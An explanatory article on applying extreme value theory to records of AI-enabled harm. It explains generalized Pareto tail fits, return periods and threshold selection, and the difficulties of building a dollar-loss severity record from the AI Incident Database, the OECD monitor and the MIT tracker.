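# Fitting extreme value models to AI harm data, and how far the fits can be extrapolated

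## What a tail fit is and what it is asked to show

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values a quantity takes, rather than its typical values. Examples include the highest flood in a century and the costliest fire an insurer will face. An extreme value analysis sets most of the data aside, fits a curve to the few largest values, and extends that curve past the largest value on record. The curve is called a tail fit because large, rare values lie in the tail, the thin far end of a distribution. *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) gives the example of a sea wall that has to withstand the sea levels of the next 100 years in a place with only ten years of measurements.

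The same problem arises with AI-enabled harm, meaning harm in which an AI system was a cause or a tool, whether through accident or misuse. Few if any such harms have been catastrophic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurance for AI agents might work, traces the public record from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit against Google over AI search results that allegedly cost the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric tens of millions of dollars in contracts. By that study's reasoning, rare and very severe events could come to dominate expected losses unless someone works to control them. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models AI subscriptions as insurance contracts, has no loss history from AI catastrophes with which to estimate how strongly losses are correlated, so the only figures available come from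 analogies such as cloud outages.

Can an analyst instead estimate from the smaller harms on record how often a catastrophe should occur? Suppose a record holds 300 AI incidents with dollar losses over five years. Fifty of the losses exceed $1 million, and the largest is $25 million. How often should we expect a loss of $25 billion, a thousand times the largest so far?

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They argue that many possible AI catastrophes have neither happened nor been imagined. They start from a simple insurance model in which events arrive at random at a steady average rate and each has a severity drawn from some distribution. Even this model requires the analyst to specify the distribution, which they say takes some knowledge of what could go wrong. A tail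 fit seems to avoid this requirement because, under certain conditions, the upper end of nearly any distribution has approximately the same two-parameter form. The analyst can estimate the two parameters from the larger events on record without knowing the rest of the distribution.

### Fitting only the exceedances

The usual method is peaks over threshold. The analyst assigns each event a severity, a single number for the size of its harm, such as dollars lost or people killed, and picks a threshold u. Events with a severity above u are called exceedances, and k is the number of exceedances. The fit leaves out events below u because many small events can pull the curve away from the large ones. In the invented example, a threshold of $1 million leaves k = 50. The analyst then models the excess, the amount by which an exceedance passes the threshold, so a loss of $4 million has an excess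 of $3 million.

The reason for choosing one particular curve is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Take events that occur independently of one another, with severities that all come from one unchanging distribution, and raise the threshold. Measured in suitable units, the excesses that remain come closer and closer to a single family of distributions, whatever the original distribution looks like lower down. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, liken this to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approach a bell curve. In symbols, with X for the severity of an event, there is a number ξ and a positive scale σ(u) such that, for z > 0,

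P( X − u > z·σ(u), given that X > u ) → (1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)

as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution. In practice the analyst fixes one high threshold, treats the limit as exact there, and writes σ for the scale at that threshold. The chance that an exceedance passes the threshold by more than y is then approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the tail of the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). The scale σ, in the units of the data, sets the general size of the excesses. A larger shape ξ (the Greek letter xi) makes the tail heavier, meaning that it thins out more slowly. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), the exponential distribution. If ξ is negative and the bracket falls below zero, the chance is zero.

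AI incidents may not meet the assumptions that events are independent and share a distribution. An exploit that spreads through many customers' AI tools, one of the scenarios in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, would produce a cluster of related losses. AI systems and their uses also change from year to year, so early and late incidents may not share a distribution. The theorem also requires that the largest value in a sample, after rescaling, approach a limiting distribution as the sample grows. According to Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, all common continuous distributions meet the condition his method needs. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, give an exception in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/log x, a tail so heavy that no rescaling produces a limit. Finally, the threshold must be high enough, but the theorem doesn't specify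 how high.

Why only this family can appear takes a few steps to see. De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, worked through them for the remaining life of a light bulb that has already burned for a long time, and noted that the same mathematics applies to heat-waves and storms. Suppose the excesses above a high threshold have settled into some form, and write S(x) for the chance that an excess is larger than x units. Now raise the threshold by y units. The events that remain are still exceedances of a high threshold, so their excesses must have the form S again, though perhaps in a larger unit, equal to A(y) of the old ones. To pass the first threshold by y + xA(y), an event has to pass it by y and then pass the new threshold by x new units, so

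S(y + xA(y)) = S(y)·S(x).

Exchanging x and y leaves the product unchanged, and this forces A(y) to equal 1 + cy for some constant c. If c is zero, the only solution is the exponential. If c is positive, the only solutions are negative powers of 1 + cx, which is the GPD with a positive shape. (De Haan left out distributions with an upper limit, which can give negative shapes.)

The relevant property is threshold stability. If excesses above u follow a GPD, then excesses above any higher threshold v that events can still exceed also follow a GPD, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) notes, alongside the limit theorem, that the GPD is the only family with this property.

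Hydrologists were fitting exceedances before the theorem was proved. They called the approach "partial duration series" (Katz, Parlange and Naveau, 2002) and, according to Coles, at first assumed the excesses were exponentially distributed. De Haan and Balkema (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*, proved the limit for shape parameters of zero or above, and Pickands independently published the general result a year later. Methods for estimating the parameters followed in the 1980s. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison write in *Modelling Time Series Extremes* that the methods were traditionally used in hydrology and insurance, and later spread to finance, climatology and atmospheric chemistry.

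### What the shape means

A negative ξ means that the tail stops at a finite upper limit. For example, Smith and Weissman fitted the yearly maximum temperatures of Kelowna, British Columbia, using the matching distribution for maxima, which has the same ξ, and let it shift with the global mean temperature. They obtained ξ = −0.29 and an upper limit of 41.6 °C for 2021, but Kelowna reached 44.6 °C on 30 June that year. A fitted upper limit is only an estimate and differs from a ceiling, which is a physical or economic limit on severity, such as the world's population.

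With ξ = 0 the tail is exponential. It has no upper limit, but it thins out fast, by a constant proportion for each unit added. Survival at very old ages follows this pattern. *Human mortality at extreme age* (2020) estimates that the chance of living at least one more year is about one half at every age above 108, so getting from 108 to 118 is about as likely as tossing ten heads in a row. Tests on lifetimes beyond 110 in *Human life is unlimited* (2017) also did not reject an exponential tail.

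A positive ξ gives a heavy tail. Far into such a tail, the probability of exceeding a given severity falls by about the same factor each time that severity is multiplied by ten. Daily rainfall has a mildly heavy tail. Coles estimated ξ at 0.184 from the 152 days above 30 millimetres in a 48-year series. Insurance claims can be far more lopsided. Smith and Weissman describe 15 years of claims by a multinational oil company, in which the largest of 393 claims made up 26% of the total and the ten largest made up 55%.

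For a heavy tail, 1/ξ is the tail index, and for large x the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−1/ξ). The density is the curve with probabilities given by the area under it, and it falls with exponent 1/ξ + 1. A power-law density with exponent 2 therefore has a tail index of 1 and a shape ξ of 1.

The tail index also determines which averages are finite. De Haan showed that the average of a power of X is finite for any power below the tail index. The variance depends on the average of X squared, and for the GPD it becomes infinite once ξ reaches 1/2. The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ), which grows without bound as ξ approaches 1. When ξ is 1 or more, the fitted tail has an infinite mean. Every actual harm is finite, but the running average of a long record from such a tail never settles, because eventually a new event is large enough to pull it up again. An insurer then has no finite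 average loss to multiply by the expected number of events. Smith and Weissman regard values of ξ above 1 as unrealistic in most applications, though not all.

### From the fit to a return period

The GPD gives the chance that an exceedance is a large one. How often large events occur depends also on how often there are exceedances at all. Smith and Weissman combine these in one model: the number of exceedances in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for independent events at a steady rate, with mean λ, and each excess comes from the GPD. For any severity x above the threshold, the expected number of events per year above x is then

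rate(x) = λ·(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

and the return period, the average time between events of at least that severity, is 1/rate(x). In the rainfall series, 152 exceedances in 48 years make λ about 3.2 a year. With Coles's estimates of 0.184 for ξ and 7.44 for σ, the daily total with a return period of 100 years comes out at 106 millimetres. That return period is about twice the length of the record.

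If σ happens to equal ξu, the bracket simplifies to 1 + (x − u)/u, which is x/u, and the chance that an exceedance is larger than x becomes

(x/u)^(−1/ξ).

This is the pure Pareto tail, a power law from the threshold upwards, and it makes rough calculations easy. In the invented example, λ is 50/5 = 10 a year, and $25 billion is 25,000 times the threshold. If ξ were 1, losses above $25 billion would occur 10/25,000 = 0.0004 times a year, a return period of 2,500 years, or 500 times the length of the record. If ξ were 0.5, the return period would be 62.5 million years. The return period therefore depends heavily on ξ, and fifty losses give only a loose estimate of it.

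The extrapolation from $25 million to $25 billion relies on threshold stability. In a pure Pareto tail with ξ = 1, one in ten losses above $1 million also exceeds $10 million, one in ten of those exceeds $100 million, and so on without limit. An analyst can check the first step and part of the second against the invented record. The record has no observations beyond that, so the calculation assumes that the proportion stays the same.

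With ξ = 1, the return period of 2,500 years means a 0.04% chance in a given year under current conditions, not a forecast for the next 2,500 years. Coles points out that return periods are meaningful only if the process stays stable, and finds it more realistic to give the yearly chance.

### Distance from the limit

The theorem guarantees that the approximation becomes good as the threshold keeps rising, but we can't tell from it how good the approximation is at $1 million with 50 losses, or at $25 billion. Coles concedes to critics that extrapolating to unseen levels takes a leap of faith, but he argues that applications require extrapolation anyway and that a technique with some rationale is better than one without. Engelke and colleagues note that where there are no data, any statistical guarantee has to come from additional assumptions. Coles's argument is a good reason to prefer the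 GPD to some other curve, but it isn't evidence that the GPD is accurate at a thousand times the largest loss.

Convergence to the limiting shape can be very slow. The normal distribution has a limiting shape of zero, but *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) notes that in practice the shape is negative. An approximation in Smith and Weissman for the largest of n normal values gives a shape of about −0.10 when n is 1,000, and still −0.04 when n is a million.

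With the lognormal distribution, a common model for losses in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed, the error runs the other way, and extrapolation makes extreme losses look too frequent. The lognormal's limiting shape is also zero, and its mean and variance are finite. Belzile and Davison give a formula for a shape that approximates the tail better at a given level than the limiting shape does. For a lognormal whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 0.98 at the level that one loss in six exceeds, and 0.36 at the level that one in a million exceeds. In the invented example, one loss in six is above $1 million, and 300 losses from this lognormal would typically look much like that record, with a largest loss of a few tens of millions of dollars. An analyst who estimated a shape of 1 from the record and used the pure Pareto formula would put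 the return period of a $25 billion loss at 2,500 years. Under the lognormal that produced the data, it is about 20 million years. If a second, heavier-tailed source of losses began to matter only above $25 million, extrapolation would instead make extreme losses look too rare, and the 300 incidents might look just the same.

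## Building a severity record from AI incident reports

The calculations so far started from a ready-made list of losses in dollars. An analyst who wants to make such a list from reports of AI incidents has to settle five things first:

- one numerical severity scale, such as US dollars at constant prices or the number of people killed
- a rule for what counts as one event
- a rule for how much an AI system must have contributed to the harm
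- a start date, after which the method of collecting incidents stayed the same
- a known reporting floor, meaning a severity above which the record holds all or nearly all events.

All five affect the fit. Without a numerical scale there are no excesses to model. The two rules determine which numbers go on the list and how large they are. The start date sets the length of the record in years, and the analyst divides the number of exceedances by that length to get λ, their yearly rate. If the threshold u is below the reporting floor, some of the smaller exceedances will be missing, so the large ones will look like a bigger share of the total than they are.

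Deaths and financial losses are the obvious scales for measuring severity. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, notes that data on tangible harms are more consistent and less noisy than data on harms that nobody can observe directly.

### The public databases

In the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, human editors group press reports into numbered incidents. The title of the AIID's May 2026 talk, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), gives the number of reports, but several reports can describe one incident. Incident numbers had reached 1618 in the May to July 2026 batch that Atherton (2026) describes in *AI Incident Roundup*, and the AIID's *Chatbot developers* page has since listed Incident 1783.

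The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds risk categories and severity ratings to the AIID's incidents, so it can't serve as an independent check on the AIID. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The third database is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which draws automatically on world news. It showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, while another OECD snapshot, with entries dated two days later, showed about 17,048. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't. One week's entries include a UN official's call for regulation and a warning from the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The analyst would have to remove entries like these before counting.

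The databases also differ in what they count as one event. The OECD monitor uses a language model to decide whether similar news summaries describe the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that articles published after the first four days are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A catastrophe would stay in the news for much longer than that, so the largest harms are the most likely to appear more than once. The AIID's editors decide by hand, and what they count as one incident varies widely in scale. In the mid-2026 batch, one incident is a $13,000 extortion call to a man in Washington and another is a network of investment scams across 15,500 web domains.

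It is hard to choose a start date for an AIID record because editors keep adding old incidents, so the count for any past year can still rise. One batch of 148 incidents includes some from as early as 2020. After reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton, an AIID editor, searched back through the local press and added a large cluster of incidents from there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and is reannotating older entries to match, so for now a consistent OECD record would start in that month.

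The mix of incidents has also changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. This makes it harder to assume that five years of incidents come from a single distribution.

Neither the AIID nor the OECD monitor has a known reporting floor. The AIID batch includes a loss of about $2,000 in Indore, India, and scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds. Incidents enter either database through publicity, and many receive none. An analyst who argues that losses above $10 million rarely escape the press would have to show it, for instance by comparing the database with court records or insurance claims.

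### Why ratings from 1 to 5 don't work

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has the most systematic severity scale of the three. It uses a language model to rate each incident from 1 (Negligible) to 5 (Catastrophic) in each of 13 categories of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how an earlier version did this. The model first summarized the reports and identified the harms. It then rated each harm using only that structured information, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications.

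Fitting a GPD requires distances between severities, since it models the excess x − u, but ratings give only an order. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, make this point about the tracker's data and so use the number of incidents at each level. In a tail fit, the analyst's choice of spacing between levels would determine the shape ξ, even though the ratings stay the same. For example, if the number of incidents at or above a level falls by a factor of ten with each level, equally spaced levels give an exponential tail, with ξ equal to 0. If each level is instead ten times as severe as the one below, ξ is 1, and if each is a hundred times as severe, ξ is 2. A fit to the raw ratings would also run into an upper limit at 5, which comes from the scale and is not evidence of how bad an incident can be.

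For some purposes, invented numerical gaps between severity levels do little harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for example, gives each level a numerical weight to track trends in autonomous vehicle incidents. Even there, the weights added little because 96% of the incidents were Negligible or Minor.

An analyst could attach dollar amounts to the levels, as MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, did for a survey in which experts estimated the likelihood of different levels of harm. For financial loss, its level 3 runs from $1 million to $100 million, level 4 from $100 million to $10 billion, and level 5 starts at $100 billion, which leaves a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. With reliable ratings on such a scale, an analyst could fit the GPD to the number of incidents in each band, using the probability that the model assigns to the band. But there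 would be only three counts above $1 million. The GPD's two parameters can usually match the proportions among three counts exactly, so the analyst could not tell a good fit from a bad one.

The ratings are also too rough for this. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a rating 1 or 2 points away from a human's, and a single point on the survey's scale can mean a factor of 100. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That is respectable for sorting incidents, but the bands are just as wide. In the June 2026 export that Giudici and colleagues used, 10 of 1,498 incidents have a 5 for direct financial harm. On the survey's scale, each would have cost $100 billion, which can't be right, so either the tracker's bands differ from the survey's or those ratings are wrong.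 Another 1,166 incidents have a 1 (Negligible), but that rating includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so they can't all be treated as small losses.

An older severity field in the AI Incident Database uses verbal levels, and its "severe" level covers both deaths and near-deaths. A near miss belongs in a safety record, but its severity measured in deaths is zero.

### Missing dollar figures

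According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, public databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs, for several reasons. Parties settle many cases out of court, and lawsuits often end months or years after the incident. An AI agent can also fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results. Developers and the companies that use their systems have detailed logs of their own failures but keep them private, and insurers have historically been reluctant to share claims data that might give them an advantage in pricing. The academic and nonprofit groups that track incidents therefore have only public information. An analyst would have to look up the losses one by one, and would end up with a subset of incidents that someone had a reason to put a price on.

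The same study presents signs that the upper end of losses per incident is rising. It cites the sequence of cases from Air Canada's chatbot to the Wolf River Electric lawsuit, a growing number of wrongful death suits that could each, by the study's estimate, settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, and experiments in which the capabilities of AI systems improved faster than their reliability. This evidence is suggestive, but the cases are hand-picked, and the largest loss tends to grow as more events occur, even if the heavy-tailed distribution they come from stays the same. With ξ = 1, doubling the number of events roughly doubles the typical largest loss. The study's index of incidents with frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, even as incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. The growth in the largest losses might therefore come entirely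 from the growth in the number of incidents, and we would need a record of dollar losses to find out.

There appears to be no published fit of a GPD to a record of AI harms. Several studies that could have used one turned to substitutes:

- *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) borrows distributions from elsewhere, partly because there is so little data on AI's impact to fit.
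- *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), on insuring AI agents, checks its categories of loss against some 10,000 public cyber incidents and takes its dollar severities from neighboring fields.
- *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) derives heavy tails from a theory of sudden jumps near a tipping point, and remarks on the dearth of empirical data.
- Carpenter and colleagues would have insurance underwriters put probabilities and losses on written scenarios.

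### The largest harm so far depends on the attribution rule

Definitions of an AI incident differ in how much the AI system must have contributed to the harm. The AIID's definition is broad. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated", and says the database doesn't independently adjudicate every claim. The OECD counts harms to which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly". CSET's framework is stricter. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the harm must be attributable to the AI system's behavior, though the system needn't be the only cause. For example, an AI hiring tool is at fault if its recommendations lead to discrimination, but an AI assistant isn't at fault if a child accidentally uses the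 phone it's on to call an expensive number.

It's also unclear which software counts as AI. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that its editors work from a growing set of rules because there are no clear lines.

The table compares a broad rule with a strict one. Most of the cases come from the AIID, where many are still allegations.

| Incident | Severity if any involvement counts | Severity if the AI system's behavior must have caused the harm |
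|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency scam with a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister | nearly $1 million | the same, if the victim wouldn't have paid without the video |
| Scam networks that reportedly used the 007TG platform | $75 million in proceeds | the part of the proceeds that AI features made possible, which is unknown |
| Ransomware attack reportedly driven by a language model | the whole loss | the whole loss if the attackers couldn't have done it otherwise, less if they could |
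| Fatal crash in Texas in which the driver reportedly said driver assistance was on | all deaths in the crash | the same only if the system was on and at fault |
| Suicide of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, for which the parents blame ChatGPT | one death | one or none, depending on whether the chatbot's replies made the difference |
| Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully claimed welfare debts by averaging incomes | more than A$1.7 billion | none, if simple arithmetic doesn't count as AI |
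| Lion Air crash of 2018, in which automated flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down | 189 deaths | none, if software with fixed rules doesn't count as AI |

When severity is measured in deaths, the broadest rule gives an absurd answer. AIID Incident 1546 concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey alone. The alert system didn't cause the earthquake, so the severity should be the number of people a correct warning would have saved, which nobody knows. The Lion Air crash is a strong candidate for the largest single event with a known toll and a well-documented software cause, but it is excluded if only systems that learn from data count. Most of the remaining events at the upper end are disputed.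 For example, one AIID entry concerns a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was purportedly implicated. Chatbot lawsuits usually concern one death or a few.

The largest loss in dollars depends just as much on the inclusion rule. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions copyright cases worth billions over the training of AI models. These qualify under the OECD's rule, which covers the development of AI systems and violations of intellectual property rights. They don't count as AI-enabled harm here, because the copying was done to build the AI system, which neither caused the copying nor was used to do it. Robodebt, if it counts, also exceeds a billion US dollars. Without these cases, the largest losses are in the tens of millions, such as the $75 million in scam proceeds and the contracts that Wolf River Electric says it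 lost. The choice of rule can therefore change the largest observation by a factor of ten or more.

It's best to write down the rule for attributing harm to AI before looking at the largest events, because a decision about a single event can change the whole fitted tail. The analyst can then repeat the fit under a broad and a strict version of the rule and report both results.

### Rounded, linked and unfinished losses

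Press reports round their figures. The loss in the Carney scam was reported as "nearly $1M", so a small error in the report could change whether it exceeds a threshold of $1 million. Rounding also produces ties at values such as $1 million, $5 million and $10 million, whereas under a GPD two losses are never exactly equal. One remedy is to place the threshold between round numbers. Another is to treat a reported $5 million as a range, such as $4.5 million to $5.5 million, and use the probability that the GPD gives to that range. Losses in pounds or rupees need converting at the exchange rate of the time, and older losses need adjusting for inflation. Converting deaths into dollars is a much bigger step, because the fitted tail then depends partly on the value placed on a life.

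Linked losses are harder to count. Suppose the $75 million in scam proceeds came from 100 victims who lost $750,000 each. With a threshold of $1 million, a record with one entry per victim would have no exceedances, while a record with one entry per network would have one, a $75 million loss. Insurers use aggregation clauses to treat losses with something in common as a single loss, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI policies specify the common factor. It could be one exploit or one faulty model release.

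Grouping by common cause suits the question about a $25 billion loss, because a loss that large would probably consist of many smaller ones with the same origin. It also brings the record closer to the independence that the theorem requires. But the rule needs a time limit. The same flight software contributed to the Lion Air crash and, a little over four months later, to the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines plane that killed 157 people. Counting these crashes as two events or as one with 346 deaths is defensible, as long as the analyst treats the rest of the record the same way.

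Some losses aren't final when the analyst collects them. A lawsuit may be pending, or the harm may still be going on, and the sum a plaintiff demands isn't necessarily the sum the plaintiff lost. Leaving out open cases is tempting but risky, because large disputes often take the longest to resolve and the record would lose some of its most important entries. If $30 million of a loss is certain and more may follow, the analyst can enter it as "at least $30 million". With a threshold of $1 million and σ in millions of dollars, that entry contributes the probability of passing $30 million given that the loss is an exceedance,

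(1 + 29ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ),

instead of the probability density at an exact figure.

### The invented record

The running example leaves out these difficulties so that the statistical ones are easier to see. The example is an invented record of 300 incidents, 50 of them above $1 million. We assume that none of the losses would have happened without an AI system, that losses with a common cause form one entry, that all amounts are final and in constant US dollars, and that the record is complete down to a level well below $1 million.

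Three hundred incidents is a plausible number. In the export that Giudici and colleagues used, at most 332 incidents have a rating above Negligible for direct financial harm, though these span the database's whole history rather than five years. The invented record is unrealistic mainly because it has a dollar figure for every incident and no gaps near the threshold.

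## Choosing the threshold

The analyst has to choose the threshold u at which the tail begins. If u is too low, ordinary losses influence a curve that should describe only extreme ones, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error. If u is too high, only a few exceedances remain and the estimate of ξ depends heavily on chance. Statisticians call these errors bias and variance, and reducing one usually increases the other.

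Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, simulated the effect of setting the threshold too low or too high. They drew 5,000 samples of 2,500 values each from a distribution that follows a power law above 100 and an exponential curve below it, then estimated the exponent using a range of thresholds. The average estimate was accurate at a threshold of 100, quickly became inaccurate as the threshold dropped below 100, and drifted only slowly as it rose above 100. They conclude that setting the threshold a little too high is probably acceptable. But an analyst has only one sample, and the average over 5,000 doesn't show how much the estimate varies from sample to sample.

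Belzile and Davison point out that real data usually change gradually from ordinary values to the tail, so there is no correct threshold to find, and simple shortcuts don't solve this. According to Clauset and colleagues, analysts in finance often keep the largest tenth of the sample, or the largest √n of n values. For 300 incidents, these give 30 and 17 exceedances. Belzile and Davison object to any fixed percentage, such as the largest tenth, because the share of the data in the fit should shrink as the sample grows.

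### The mean excess plot

The mean excess at a threshold v is the average amount by which the losses above v exceed it. If the excesses above u follow a GPD with ξ below 1, then for any higher threshold v

mean excess at v = (σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). To draw the plot, the analyst takes each loss in turn as v, averages the excesses of all the larger losses, and plots that average against v. The line rises for a heavy tail, stays flat for an exponential one and falls for a tail with an upper limit. The analyst then sets the threshold where the plot starts to look straight. The slope also gives a rough estimate of ξ: a slope of 1, for example, means that ξ is 0.5.

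The plot is unreliable at its right-hand end, where each point averages only a few losses. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, simulated 50,000 values from an exact Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5. Their plot should have been straight, but its upper end was so scattered that they left out the top 250 points before fitting a line. The invented record has only 50 losses above $1 million, so leaving out the top 250 points would remove all of them.

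The mean excess plot fails at any sample size when ξ is 1 or more. The mean excess doesn't exist for such heavy tails, but the analyst can still average the losses in the sample and draw a plot. Ghosh and Resnick proved that this plot approaches a random curve instead of a fixed line as the sample grows. Any positive slope fitted to it converts to a ξ below 1. In one simulation with a true ξ of 2, the fitted slope was about 7,781, which converts to a ξ of 0.9999. An analyst who relies on the plot could therefore conclude that average losses are finite when they aren't.

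The plot can also make a lighter tail look heavy. Ghosh and Resnick simulated 100,000 values from a lognormal distribution, whose limiting shape parameter ξ is zero. Their estimates of ξ fell only from 0.25 to 0.21 as they narrowed the plot to higher thresholds. They could see a slight curve in the plot, but they knew what to look for because they had simulated the data.

### The parameter stability plot

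Another check uses threshold stability, which means that ξ should stay the same at every threshold above a suitable one. The analyst fits the GPD at a series of thresholds and plots each estimate of ξ with its 95% confidence interval. The analyst then usually chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is consistent with those at all higher thresholds. Unlike the mean excess plot, this plot also works when ξ is 1 or more.

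In *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023) plotted the estimated shape parameter ξ against the threshold for 1,000 simulated values that follow a GPD exactly above 1.0. The plot's intervals allowed any threshold above about 0.3. They also plotted 154 measurements from the River Nidd in Yorkshire, a well-known difficult case. The estimated ξ is about 0.5 at low thresholds, which implies a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite, and about −0.5 at high thresholds, which implies that the tail has an upper limit.

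With a small sample, the plot too easily makes a low threshold look acceptable. The confidence intervals widen as the threshold rises, so almost any estimate from a low threshold is consistent with the estimates at higher ones. Estimates at neighboring thresholds also come from nearly the same losses, which makes the plot look smoother than the evidence warrants. When Belzile and Davison turned the usual reading of the plot into an automatic rule, it mostly gave very low thresholds.

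### Testing the fit

Stable estimates don't show that the GPD fits well, so analysts also test the fit itself. Clauset and colleagues set out the steps for a power law, and the same steps work for a GPD:

1. Fit the model to the exceedances and measure the distance between the fitted curve and the data.
2. Simulate many samples of the same size from the fitted model.
3. Refit the model to each simulated sample and measure the distance again.
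4. Calculate the p-value, the share of simulated samples that lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do from theirs.

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a poor fit. Clauset and colleagues reject the model when p is 0.1 or less. An analyst can choose a threshold by repeating the test at each candidate and taking the lowest one that passes.

Passing the goodness-of-fit test means little when few values exceed the threshold. Clauset and colleagues applied the test to samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. With 100 values or fewer, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three, so the test could not rule out a power law even for the lognormal and exponential samples. The model may therefore be wrong at the lowest threshold that passes, with too few values above it to reveal the error.

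Rounded losses can distort the choice of threshold. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, rounding the data drastically changed how often one threshold selection procedure chose the lowest candidate, because the software compared the rounded data with unrounded simulated samples. They suggest rounding the simulated samples too. An analyst of AI incidents would need to do this, since so many of the losses are rounded figures from press reports.

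Murphy and colleagues measure how well a GPD fits above each candidate threshold, without setting a cutoff for an acceptable fit. At each threshold they resample the exceedances many times, fit a GPD to each resample, and average the gaps between the quantiles of the fitted curve and those of the resample. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data lies. They choose the threshold with the smallest average gap. Resampling matters because using only the observed sample led to higher and more variable thresholds in their tests. The procedure did better than the existing automatic ones in their simulations, but it still gives a single threshold when many may be compatible with the record.

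### The Clauset–Shalizi–Newman rule

The best-known automatic rule for power laws also minimizes a distance. Clauset and colleagues try each value in the data as the threshold, fit a pure Pareto tail above it, and calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, over all severities x, between the share of exceedances above x in the data and in the fitted model. They choose the threshold with the smallest distance. If the threshold is too low, the gap is large because the model doesn't fit the data just above it, and if it is too high, the gap tends to be large because small samples fluctuate. They applied the rule to 24 datasets, including the intensity of wars and the deaths in terrorist attacks.

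The rule needs no judgment from the analyst, but it needs a lot of data. In a deliberately difficult test, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 values in the power-law part of the sample to estimate accurately where that part began. The invented record has about 50 values above $1 million.

With less data, the chosen threshold tends to be too high. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (Drees, Janßen and colleagues, 2018) studies the simplest case, in which every value comes from an exact Pareto distribution, so the best choice is to keep them all. In large samples, the minimum distance rule still discards more than half the values about 8% of the time. With 100 values, the typical error in the tail index is 33% larger than when using the whole sample. The usual 95% confidence intervals, which treat the threshold as known, miss the true value more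 than 8% of the time instead of 5%.

*Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a software package for fitting power laws, also notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is insensitive to differences in the far tail. Most exceedances lie just above the threshold, so the largest gap between the empirical and fitted distributions usually does too. The Anderson–Darling distance gives the tail more weight, but Clauset and colleagues found that using it raised the threshold by a factor of ten or more, leaving too few values. *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* (Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2012) reports that the full method, including its test of fit, can reject a power law even when the data were simulated from one.

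### Averaging over thresholds

The analyst can fit the model at every candidate threshold and average the results instead of choosing one. Belzile and Davison describe a method by Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan that weights each threshold by how well its fit predicts the largest observations. To measure this, the method leaves out one observation at a time, fits the model to the rest, and calculates the probability density that the model gives to the omitted value. This averaging method was competitive in all of Belzile and Davison's simulations.

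An advantage of averaging is that it accounts for uncertainty about the threshold. Murphy and colleagues show that confidence intervals which ignore this uncertainty are considerably too narrow. They instead use a double bootstrap, which resamples the data repeatedly and lets the threshold vary along with the estimates. This brought the intervals close to their intended accuracy.

In a small sample, however, the data provide little basis for weighting some thresholds more than others. Even with samples of 2,000, Belzile and Davison found that the weights were spread fairly evenly over most of the candidate thresholds. When the weights are this even, the average depends mainly on which thresholds the analyst included.

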